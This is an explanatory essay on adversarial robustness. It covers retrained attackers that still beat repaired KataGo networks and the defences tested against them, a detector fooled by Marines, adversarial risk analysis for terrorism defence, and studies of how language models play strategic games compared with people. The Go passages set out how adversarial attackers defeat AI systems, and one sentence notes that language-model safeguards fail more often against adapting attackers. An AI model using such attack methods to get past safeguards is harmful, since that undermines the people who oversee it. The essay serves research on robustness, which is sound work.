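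Wang and colleagues then resumed the attacker's training against the repaired networks, using about half as much computing as the original attack. Afterwards the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but placed them elsewhere on the board. Its win rate against the older KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so it had adapted to a new opponent rather than simply becoming better at Go. The 94.1% success rate described one fixed attacker, so nobody could have used it to predict the results of the next 50 attempts by an attacker that was still learning.

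The repair did make attacks require more computation. Extrapolating from their results, Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that winning more than 90% of games against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 days of computing on one graphics processor of their reference type. An attack on the earlier KataGo reached a 94% win rate with about 1,200 such days. They think that much more training of the kind used in the repair could plausibly make an attack impractical.

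Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was Wu's, which they tested in KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024 with at least twice as much exposure to ring positions. Against the December network, they found another ring attack and a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This second attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, already a superhuman setting, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

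For the second defence, the researchers ran a nine-round arms race, training KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each new KataGo usually beat every attacker it had met so far. The last attacker still won 42% of games against the last KataGo at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a new attacker outside the arms race, using less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

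The third defence was a different type of network. At the time, KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program around a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They estimated that it played as well as the best humans when given enough search. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which played like a beginner and had never played against this program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

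The table gives results for retrained ring attackers from both studies. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute where several team members worked.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by a retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
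| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

These percentages are not a ranking of the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training. Each is a lower limit on how often the program can lose, since a longer search might find a better attack.

In all these experiments, defending against a known attack took little computing. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, which limited how many kinds of attack it could learn from. Human players barely notice the differences between ring attacks and can defend against all of them about equally well, but KataGo's training on one version did not carry over reliably to the others. Similarly, tests of language model safeguards find more failures when attackers adapt than when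 the tests are fixed.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The paper reports that, on 24 recorded games by the original attacker, the probability of a successful attack fell from 70% with a purely convolutional network to 24% with the mixed one. This suggests that the mixed network evaluates rings better. But the attacker's moves were recorded, so it could not adapt to the new network. A fixed attacker had earlier dropped to zero wins against KataGo, then started winning again after it was retrained.

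The KataGo project announced in August 2026 that it was switching self-play to transformer networks, which it describes as stronger and more efficient. It rates its networks by games against other KataGo networks, and it acknowledges that this may inflate the ratings slightly. Such games had not revealed the ring weakness in 2022, so a higher rating is not evidence that the weakness is gone. The experiment with a transformer program gives some reason to expect that it remains, although that program was weaker than KataGo and had a different design from the new networks.

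### Whether deeper search solves the problem

KataGo gets somewhat better at noticing the trap when it looks further ahead. The original attacker's win rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at 10 million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the 72% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, but the decline is real. Looking further ahead also helped in studies of individual positions. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

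An attacker can train against deeper search. The final attacker had practised against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits. In a sample of its wins, KataGo's last chance to save the game came about eight moves before the capture, compared with six for an attacker trained against less search. Those extra moves make the trap harder for search to find, because the number of possible continuations grows very fast with each one. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

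Search is also slow. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Search is best seen as a way to make attacks harder, and it seems to work better when combined with training on known attacks. The separate attacker in the arms-race experiment, for instance, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096.

### Whether Go is a special case

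Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A game of Go is long, and a single misjudged group can erase a player's whole lead. The attacker could also play unlimited practice games against an exact, unchanging copy of its opponent, whereas few thieves have a copy of a bank's fraud detector to practice against.

Tseng and colleagues argue that a robust Go system should have been relatively easy to build. Go programs play far better than people, while many other AI systems struggle to match human performance. An opponent can only place a stone or pass, so there are few ways to interfere. And because Go is already a contest, making a program harder to beat does not require sacrificing ordinary performance, as it sometimes does with image classifiers.

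Their argument that robustness is hard to achieve is persuasive, but it doesn't show how common such weaknesses are. The ring attack works against at least six strong Go programs, but these probably all learned by much the same kind of self-play, so they are stronger evidence than a single case but much weaker than six independent ones. Programs for poker and the board game Stratego use other training methods, which both Go studies consider promising.

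Some evidence comes from settings other than Go. Earlier researchers had trained attackers against simulated robots, but those robots performed worse than humans, so their losses could have been due to a general lack of skill. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined environments shared by several programs that had each learned by trial and error. It reports that retrained defences collapsed when the attackers trained again and appeared in different numbers. This matches the pattern in Go, though the evidence comes from simulations with programs much less capable than KataGo.

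Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), as retold in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, describes how Marines defeated a detection system. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing the system to recognise people approaching a squad of soldiers. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day the engineers made the test a game, which a Marine would win by touching the system's robot undetected. Eight Marines tried, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked with a stripped fir tree held in front of him.

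If a detector spots each person 94% of the time, independently, it will miss eight in a row about once in six billion trials. The story doesn't give a detection rate, but the calculation shows that a success rate measured on walking people would have been a poor guide to how well the system detected people who were trying not to look like people. The Marines knew what the training data looked like and avoided resembling it. Unlike the attacking Go program, they didn't need a copy of the system or a million practice games.

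The story is an anecdote and much weaker evidence than the Go experiments. Scharre heard it from Phil Root, a DARPA official, and it describes one day with eight participants. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023. The account also gives no confidence figures, so it shows that the detector failed but not that it was overconfident. A system that reported a 40% chance of a person under the box but sounded an alarm only above 50% would also have missed the Marines.

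## Treating an opponent's choice as a matter of chance

The Marines who beat the detector in Scharre's story had spent six days helping to train it before they chose their disguises. Planners who protect ports, airports or computer networks can face opponents with a similar advantage, but a common planning method ignores that advantage. The planner treats the past frequency of each kind of attack as a fixed probability and picks the defence with the lowest expected loss. This works for earthquakes, because reinforcing buildings in one city doesn't make an earthquake in the next city more likely, but guarding one airport may well send an attacker to another.

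### One guard and two targets

Suppose a defender has two targets and one guard. Losing target A would cost 10 and losing target B would cost 6. In the past neither target had a guard, every attack succeeded, and 94% of attacks went to A. A guard cuts an attack's chance of success from 1 to 0.2. If the defender puts the guard at A and treats the 94% as fixed, the expected loss per attack is

$$0.94 \times (0.2 \times 10) + 0.06 \times 6 = 2.24.$$

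An attacker who sees the guard can expect to do damage worth 2 at A or 6 at B, so he attacks B. The expected loss is 6, more than two and a half times the forecast.

The 94% may describe past attacks accurately, but it estimates $P(\text{A} \mid \text{no guard})$. The calculation should use $P(\text{A} \mid \text{guard at A})$, which is 0 for this attacker.

The table compares the two calculations for several defences. The last row adds another option, a fence around each target that halves an attack's chance of success.

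| Defence | Expected loss if 94% of attacks still go to A | Loss if the attacker sees the defence and does the most damage he can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.76 | 10 |
| Guard at A | 2.24 | 6 |
| Guard at B | 9.47 | 10 |
| Fences at both | 4.88 | 5 |

A is the better of the two fixed positions for the guard in both columns, so the wrong probability doesn't always lead to the wrong choice. But it exaggerates what the guard is worth. With fixed probabilities the guard saves 7.52 per attack, whereas against the observant attacker the saving is only 4. A defender who expects one attack and pays 5 for the guard will therefore lose by it. The wrong probability also makes the guard look much better than the fences, although the fences do better against an attacker who can see them. (Placing the guard at random can beat either fixed position, because the attacker can't tell which target is exposed.)

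In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) studied the general problem of dividing a limited budget among sites. They found that the best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on the sites where it has the most impact, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread it to limit the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Dividing the budget proportionally, which they describe as common practice, matches neither policy.

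### The dispute over bioterrorism

The US Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006 and asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review it. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. The reviewers also objected that the assessment did not treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. The department replied that it would adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", so it could still decide which ones qualified.

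Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the department's general approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Engineers developed probabilistic risk analysis for systems such as nuclear reactors. For terrorism, the version that Ezell and colleagues recommended multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}) \times \text{consequence}.$$

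Critics said that assigning a probability to a terrorist attack makes no sense, because terrorists choose what to do. Ezell and colleagues answered that every probability depends on what the assessor knows, and that in this respect terrorists are not fundamentally different from natural hazards or machines.

This point about probability is hard to fault. The defender in the example can estimate how likely an attack on A is given everything she knows, including that the guard is in plain view. Under probability theory, her answer need not be 94%. The mistake is to reuse a number she assessed before there was a guard. This is easy to do when a formula has a single term for the probability of attack, because nothing in the formula shows that the term must be reassessed for each defence.

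*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) is the main reply. Brown and Cox had both helped write the 2008 review, so their article develops the reviewers' criticism and doesn't independently confirm it. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, for which the defender may have prepared, and the bottom two, which may be too hard. He picks the third, and the attacks that the experts called most likely never happen. Another attacker carries out whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed. The experts are then right about what he attempts, but they would have been just as right if they had ranked the attacks at random.

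Keeping the analysis secret prevents both of these problems, but Brown and Cox argue it isn't enough. Suppose an attacker must choose between plan A, which both sides give a 30% chance of succeeding, and plan B, which they give 60%. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, so on these figures he picks B, and the defender should prepare heavily for B.

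But the attacker may be able to do research first. If he can find out for certain whether B would work, there is a 60% chance that he learns it would and uses it, and a 40% chance that he learns it would not and tries A. Brown and Cox calculate that heavy preparation for B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while light preparation for both saves 576,000. They also consider an attacker who can research both plans and prefers A when both would work. Their figures imply these expected deaths:

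| What the attacker can find out | Heavy preparation for B | Light preparation for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would change his choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The probability of an attack on A is 0, 40% or 30% in the three rows, although the defender has the same information in each. Brown and Cox therefore advise a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn to consider all these possibilities and choose the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest, which here is light preparation for both.

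In this example, the defender's risk is higher when the attacker can research both plans than when he learns nothing useful. With research, he attacks 72% of the time and always succeeds, whereas without useful information he always attacks but succeeds only 60% of the time. The paper nevertheless concludes that the risk is lowest when he can research both plans, because he then sometimes gives up.

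Another of their examples shows how accurate attack records can mislead. In the records, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B 11% of the time, so a defender would naturally strengthen the defences against A. The attackers know, but the records don't show, that elite teams carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary teams nearly all of the B attacks. Elite teams succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, and ordinary teams in 5% and 10%. Both kinds of team are therefore about twice as likely to succeed with B, so if better defences against A push them towards B, they will succeed more often than they did before.

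Both sides qualify their positions. Ezell and colleagues claimed only that expected consequences are a "useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk, a claim that allows for more detailed analysis. Brown and Cox accept that traditional analysis gives the right answer when research wouldn't change the attacker's choice, as in the first row of the table. They also accept that a defender can model what the attacker may learn, but they object that analysts leave this out and ask experts for a probability instead.

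The main remaining dispute is whether experts can supply usable probabilities of attack. Brown and Cox say that expert judgements about what other nations, combatants and leaders will do tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. They cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political experts, which bears only indirectly on terrorism. The rest of their case consists of invented examples, which prove that the traditional method can fail but can't show how often it does.

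### Whether an opponent's move can have a probability

Decision theorists had argued about a more basic version of this question. A Bayesian treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence arrives. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) explored what follows if players reason this way about their opponents. According to the philosopher Isaac Levi's summary in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998), their view is that a player should use all the available evidence about how the other players behave to assign probabilities to their moves, then choose the option with the highest expected value.

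This leaves out much of traditional game theory, which is a search for solution concepts, or general rules for what rational players will do. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Kadane and Larkey pointed out that players who follow their advice can all be rational without reaching one.

The economist John Harsanyi objected in his *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that rejecting solution concepts throws away the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. In his view, people should assign probabilities to an opponent's move by working out what the opponent has reason to do. He added that game theory can help people form reasonable expectations even about opponents who are not completely rational.

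In the two-target example, Kadane and Larkey's approach allows the defender to believe that 94% of attacks will still go to A after she posts the guard, or that none will. Their advice to use all the evidence counts against 94%, since the record comes from a time when A had no guard, but she can't tell from it how far to lower the figure.

Under Harsanyi's approach, the defender reaches a definite prediction that the attacker will choose B, because he can do damage worth 6 there and only 2 at A. This assumes that he sees the guard and values the targets as she does. If A is a famous monument, he may value it at 40 and B at 6. Even with the guard, attacking A is then worth $0.2 \times 40 = 8$ to him, so he chooses A. A defender who assumed that he shared her valuations would wrongly predict an attack on B.

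The old record gives a reason to doubt the shared valuations. If every attacker had valued A at 10 and B at 6 and could have reached either, they all would have chosen A when neither target had a guard, but 6% chose B. Those attackers may have cared more about B or been unable to reach A. Either way, the record contains information about attackers that the simplest game-theoretic analysis leaves out, which supports Kadane and Larkey's advice to use the record.

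Their advice works better when combined with Harsanyi's. Let $r$ be the value an attacker puts on A divided by the value he puts on B, and suppose that attackers differ only in $r$. Without a guard, an attacker chooses A if $r$ is more than 1. With a guard at A, he chooses A only if $0.2r$ is more than 1, that is, if $r$ is more than 5. The record suggests that $r$ is above 1 for 94% of attackers, but it doesn't show how many have an $r$ above 5, because attackers with an $r$ of 2 or 10 all went to A.

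If $s$ is the share of attackers with $r$ above 5, the expected loss with the guard at A is

$$2s + 6(1-s) = 6 - 4s.$$

Since $s$ can be anything from 0 to 0.94, the loss can be anything from 6 down to 2.24. The fixed-probability calculation therefore gives the lowest loss consistent with the record. That figure would be correct only if every attacker who preferred A wanted it more than five times as much as B.

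Unlike the guard, the fences halve the chance of success at both targets, so attackers with $r$ above 1 still prefer A. The old 94% therefore still holds, and the expected loss of 4.88 is correct. The expected loss with the guard is $6 - 4s$, which is lower only if $s$ is more than 0.28, meaning that more than 28% of attackers would go for A even with the guard there.

### Adversarial risk analysis

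Adversarial risk analysis extends this reasoning to more complicated decisions. The defender models the attacker's decision, including her uncertainty about what he wants and believes, and uses the model to work out how likely each attack is. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) presents the method as an alternative to classical game theory. It advises only one side, so it doesn't have to solve both sides' problems at once.

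When the attacker sees the defence first, the defender chooses the defence $d$ that minimises

$$\sum_a L(d,a)\,P(a \mid d),$$

where $L(d,a)$ is her expected loss if attack $a$ follows defence $d$. The fixed-probability method uses $P(a)$, the same for every defence. In adversarial risk analysis, $P(a \mid d)$ is the defender's probability that $a$ would be the attacker's best choice after he sees $d$. She can estimate it by simulating many possible attackers. For each one, a computer draws a set of goals and beliefs at random from the range she considers plausible, then finds the attack that this attacker would prefer. If 1,500 of 10,000 simulated attackers would still choose A with a guard there, $P(\text{A} \mid \text{guard at A})$ is 15%. The expected loss in the two-target example is then 5.4, and she should build the fences.

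Rios and Rios Insua work through an example about hijacking in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. The government must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, and terrorists must decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing the government's choice. The government assigns an 80% probability to facing attackers who can analyse its decision and 20% to facing attackers about whom it knows less. In simulations, 84% of the first kind and 39% of the second attempt a hijacking, or 75% overall. On a scale from 0 to 100, the government's expected utility (a measure of how good the outcomes are for it) is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without.

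Those inputs come from the imagined defender's judgement, so it matters how wrong they could be before the advice changed. Given the other figures in the example, marshals are the better choice whenever the chance of an attempted hijacking exceeds about 31%. The estimates for both kinds of attacker are above that, so marshals would still be the right decision even if the defender were badly mistaken about which kind she faces.

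Another of their examples shows how much a predicted attack can depend on the defence. A defender has split her resources equally between two sites, and a site's chance of surviving an attack equals its share. The attacker doesn't know the split, and the defender believes he probably overestimates site 1's share. She can move some resources while he watches. Her best choice is to move 15% of the total from site 1 to site 2, which then has 65%. She gives a 94% probability to an attack on site 2, because the attacker will probably still think it is the weaker one. The attacked site survives about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if she moves nothing. If she moved 15% the other way, the probability of an attack on site 2 would be only 41%.

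This kind of analysis can go on forever. To predict the attacker, the defender may need to know what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, and so on. Game theorists usually stop the regress by assuming common knowledge, which means that each side knows the other's goals and beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides hide what they know. They continue the analysis only as far as the defender has information. At the last step, she uses a distribution that expresses ignorance, such as one that treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. She then checks whether a different distribution would change the recommendation. If it would, she needs more information. According to Banks and colleagues, experiments indicate that people rarely reason more than two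 levels deep except in highly structured games such as chess, so a few steps may often be enough.

Adversarial risk analysis keeps Kadane and Larkey's personal probabilities but derives them from the opponent's reasons, as Harsanyi wanted. It only partly answers his objection. The defender no longer has to guess how likely an attack is, but she must still judge what attackers want, what they believe and what they can do. Some of this can come from past attacks or intelligence reports. The rest comes from experts, and Brown and Cox doubt that experts can predict attackers. But the experts are asked narrower questions, such as how much an attacker would value a monument, and they may be better able to answer those.

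The resulting percentages are also hard to check. Testing whether an estimate of 75% is calibrated would require many comparable decisions by comparable attackers, and large terrorist attacks are too rare for that. Computer security may be a better place to test such estimates because attacks are more frequent. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) describes a model in which attackers see an organisation's protective measures before deciding whether to attack. The model still treats unintentional physical threats as matters of chance, so an organisation can plan for accidents and attacks together.

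Another drawback is that every version of the method takes significant effort, as Banks and colleagues acknowledge. They say the probabilities of the opponent's actions are the hardest part to obtain. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) says that the models grow exponentially as decisions become more complicated, and that the defender's model of the attacker's decision usually grows exponentially too. It proposes simulation methods that find approximate answers in a feasible time.

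A defender may also be wrong about how the attacker makes decisions. Rios and Rios Insua assume that the attacker maximises expected utility, and they cite research suggesting that terrorists tend to use their limited resources where they can cause significant damage with a high chance of success. Banks and colleagues more cautiously allow that an opponent may calculate carefully, follow a simple rule or choose at random, and they recommend giving each possibility some probability. They call not knowing which applies "concept uncertainty".

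Uncertainty about whether attackers look at the defences can matter as much as uncertainty about their goals. Suppose that in the two-target example 30% of attackers never look at the defences and go to A 94% of the time, as before. The other 70% see the guard and go to B. The probability of an attack on A is then $0.3 \times 0.94$, or about 28%, and the guard and the fences are almost equally good. The fences are the better choice if fewer attackers act from habit, and the guard is better if more do.

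## What AI systems assume about how people behave

Whether the guard or the fences were the better defence depended on how many attackers look at the defences before they act. A defender could ask an AI system to predict this, and the system would base its answer on what people have written or on choices that researchers have recorded. Systems built on such data can predict many people well and still misjudge an opponent. They may overestimate how far people reason, how alike they behave, or how honest they are.

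### How a model learns to predict people

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. At each point it gives every possible next word a probability,

$$P(\text{next word} \mid \text{text so far}).$$

Much of that text describes what people do, so a model that predicts it well learns a lot about human behaviour. For example, a story in which someone receives an insulting offer usually continues with a refusal. But the text also includes textbooks and exam answers that describe what a perfectly rational person would do. A model asked about a famous game may therefore give the textbook answer instead of the typical player's. Developers then train the model further to be helpful, which changes its answers again.

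Researchers can also fit a model directly to recorded choices. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, did this for rock-paper-scissors. Their programs take the earlier rounds of a game and give a probability for each possible next move, and the fitting process makes the moves that players really chose as probable as possible. The result is an estimate of

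$$P(\text{choice} \mid \text{situation, the people in the data}).$$

Like the bank's fraud score, it describes how a particular group behaved under particular circumstances.

### Levels of reasoning in a guessing game

Economists use a game to study how far people think ahead. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

People who pick at random will average about 50. Two-thirds of 50 is 33, so a player who expects the others to pick at random should choose 33. A player who expects the others to have worked that out should choose 22, and one who expects them to choose 22 should choose 15. This is level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all, and a level-k player makes the best reply to players at level k − 1. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging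 Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) uses the formula

$$\text{guess at level } k = 50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k,$$

which gives about 7 at level 5 and about 1 at level 10.

Unlimited reasoning leads to 0, the game's Nash equilibrium. If everyone picks 0, the target is 0, and nobody can do better by changing. Players can also reach 0 by ruling out numbers from the top of the range. The target can't exceed two-thirds of 100, so no sensible player picks more than 66. If everyone stays at or below 66, no sensible player picks more than 44, and so on down to 0 in eleven steps.

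A guess of 0 is usually poor against real people. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play in groups of three for a £3 prize. The students' average guess was 29, and only three chose 0. If a large group averaged 29, the target would be about 19, so a guess of 0 would miss by about 19. The best guess is roughly one step of reasoning ahead of the other players, and a player who knows only the rules can't tell how many steps the others will take.

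(In a group of three, each player's own number is a third of the average, which makes the steps larger. If the other two average 50, the number that hits the target is 29 instead of 33. An average guess of 29 is therefore about what a single step of reasoning would produce.)

### Whether models expect too much rationality

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), the independent researcher Po Han Teo collected fifteen comparisons of language models with people. Teo reports that one of them, by Alekseenko and colleagues (2025), found that language models systematically played the guessing game with more sophistication than the people in the original experiments. The models guessed as if the other players reasoned further than people do.

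Another of the comparisons, by Kitadai and colleagues (2024), used the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the sum. Kitadai and colleagues found that the better their simulated players could reason, the closer the results came to the theoretical solution rather than to the results of experiments with people. If that holds more widely, a more capable model could be a worse guide to how people behave.

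Teo suggests that models reproduce the published solutions of famous games, whereas people have to work them out with limited time and attention. This is plausible, but it is not an experimental result, and at least one case fits it poorly. In February 2024 Barak and Costa-Gomes gave the guessing game to two chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Both chose 50, the level-0 answer, although economists had been publishing the solution for decades. ChatGPT's explanation also confused the game with a different one. Rewording a game can help separate memory from reasoning, and *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* disguised its description of the guessing game for this reason.

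How a model plays is also different from how it predicts people will play. A model that picks 0 may predict that everyone else will pick 0, or it may be repeating a textbook answer without making a forecast. To find out, researchers have to ask for the forecast separately. Barak and Costa-Gomes did this with their students, who spread 17 tokens, one for each other person in the session, over 20 ranges of numbers to show what they expected the others to choose. In the two-player version of the game, only 17 of the 72 students chose a number plausibly consistent with their own forecast.

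If people's choices are such a poor guide to what they expect, a model's choices may be too. Most of the comparisons Teo lists measure how models play. They give fairly good evidence that some models play more rationally than people, but much weaker evidence that those models would overestimate how rationally people play if asked for a forecast.

### Repeated games

When a game is repeated, players can learn about a particular opponent instead of relying on what people do in general. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested six models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families in 50-round games of rock-paper-scissors. The opponents were two simple programs, or bots, that people had faced in an earlier experiment. Each bot followed its rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss:

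- The "stay" bot repeated its move after a win. After a loss, it switched to the move that beats its last one.
- The "switch" bot repeated its move after a loss. After a win, it switched to the move that its last one beats, for example from paper to rock.

On average, people beat the stay bot by 2.0 wins and the switch bot by 6.4. The models beat the stay bot by 4.5 wins but lost to the switch bot by 6.4.

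A single habit can explain the models' results against both bots. After a loss, many models tended to switch to the move that their last one beats. Suppose a model plays rock, loses to paper, and switches to scissors. It will probably beat the stay bot, which is likely to repeat paper, but lose again to the switch bot, which is likely to change to rock. The same thing can happen in the next round. People adjusted their habits to the bot they faced, while the models changed very little. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because each model played each bot only three times and one model, DeepSeek-R1, accounts for more than half of the average deficit against the switch bot.

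The models also varied less than people did. Zheng and colleagues found that human players whose moves depended on the last result followed several different rules, while the models mostly shared one. This can mislead someone who uses a language model to simulate opponents. In the two-target example, where 30% of attackers ignored the guard, the chance of an attack on A was about 28%. A model that simulated the most common kind of attacker nearly every time would send almost all of its attacks to B. The defender might then put the chance of an attack on A at 2%, which would be badly overconfident even though the model was right about the typical attacker.

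Some more recent models adapt much better. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues compared four models with 411 people in games of 300 rounds against 15 bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the bots with fixed rules, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS 120B, an open model, did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the games went on. The researchers worked for Google, which makes Gemini, but GPT-5.1, a competitor's model, also did well. The two studies used different bots and games of different lengths, so newer models may not be the whole reason for the improvement, but clearly not all language models play rigidly.

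A model that plays a game better than people do may not play like them. For each type of player, the researchers searched for the simplest program that predicted its moves well. The program for people tracked how often the opponent had chosen each move. The programs for the Gemini models also took account of which move came before, and the one for GPT-5.1 tracked still more detail. The program for people predicted the models' moves less well than the models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true. If a developer had one of these models play and used its moves to forecast what a person would do, the forecast would therefore be based on a different kind of player.

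None of the programs accounted for an opponent who was also studying the player. In this respect, both people and models behaved as level-1 players, and both won less often against bots that tracked their moves. These players seem to have expected too little reasoning from their opponents, whereas the models' low guesses suggest that the models expected too much.

The prisoner's dilemma tests cooperation in a similar way. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version Zheng and colleagues used, both get 65 if they cooperate and 35 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 100 and the other gets 10. A player always gets more from a single round by defecting, but players who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate. The table shows how often they cooperated.

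| Chance of another round | Cooperation by people | Cooperation by language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| 75% | 37.6% | 37.8% |

People cooperated much more when another round was likely, but the models hardly changed. The models responded more to wording. When the instructions said the game was one round long, rather than that there was no chance of a second round, the models' cooperation fell from 33% to 16%, although the game was the same. People cooperated about 10% of the time under either description. The models' averages also don't show how extremely the models differed from one another. With no chance of another round, Claude 3.5 always cooperated and DeepSeek-R1 never did.

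People don't follow the rational strategy closely either, even when they know how their opponent will play. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that they knew would cooperate until they defected and always defect after that. Only 1–3% of them made the choice that rational-choice theory predicts every time, and only 3–8% made it at least 95% of the time. A system that assumed rational play would have been wrong about nearly everyone at least once.

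### How people treat machines

Most records of human behaviour show how people treat other people. A system that deals with people itself needs a different probability, since

$$P(\text{cooperate} \mid \text{partner is human}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{cooperate} \mid \text{partner is a machine})$$

may not be equal. Deroy (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, reports nine experiments in which participants played with either another person or an AI agent. They expected the AI agents to be as cooperative as people, but they were less willing to cooperate in return. LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a press release about the study, gives the example of a driver who would let another driver go first but wouldn't give way to a self-driving car. A car that had learned only from encounters between human drivers would then overestimate how often people give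 way to it.

In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) found that participants in one-shot prisoner's dilemma games were as likely to cooperate with an artificial agent as with a person, but in repeated games they were less likely to cooperate with the agent. The researchers also recorded what participants expected their partners to do. Participants were more likely to defect while expecting cooperation when their partner was an artificial agent than when it was a human, even though the agent was acting on behalf of a human. A cooperative reputation, which normally encourages people to cooperate, may therefore make them more likely to exploit a machine.

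*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), an overview of the field, describes this "machine penalty" as a recurring finding that nonetheless depends on norms, incentives and the structure of the interaction. Deroy and other researchers found in 2025 that people in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while people in Japan treated the two alike.

People may cooperate with an AI system as much as with a person if they can talk to it first. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemma games with GPT-5.2 as the partner. Participants who could not communicate with the model cooperated 49% of the time. When they could chat with it before each game, the rate rose to 84%, which was no lower than with a human partner. But participants tended to treat a human partner the way that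 partner treated them, while they tended to cooperate with the model whatever it did. A forecast based on how people treat each other could therefore get the overall rate right and still be wrong about how people respond when the model defects.

People's expectations of machines can be wrong too. The students in the experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes played the guessing game again after learning that their two opponents would be ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess fell from 29 to 23, and the share who chose 0 rose from 4% to 15%. Six of the 11 students who chose 0 said the models could reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 and sharing the prize.

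Some of the change may have come from practice, because every student played against people first. When the researchers excluded the session that began with the human version, the average difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

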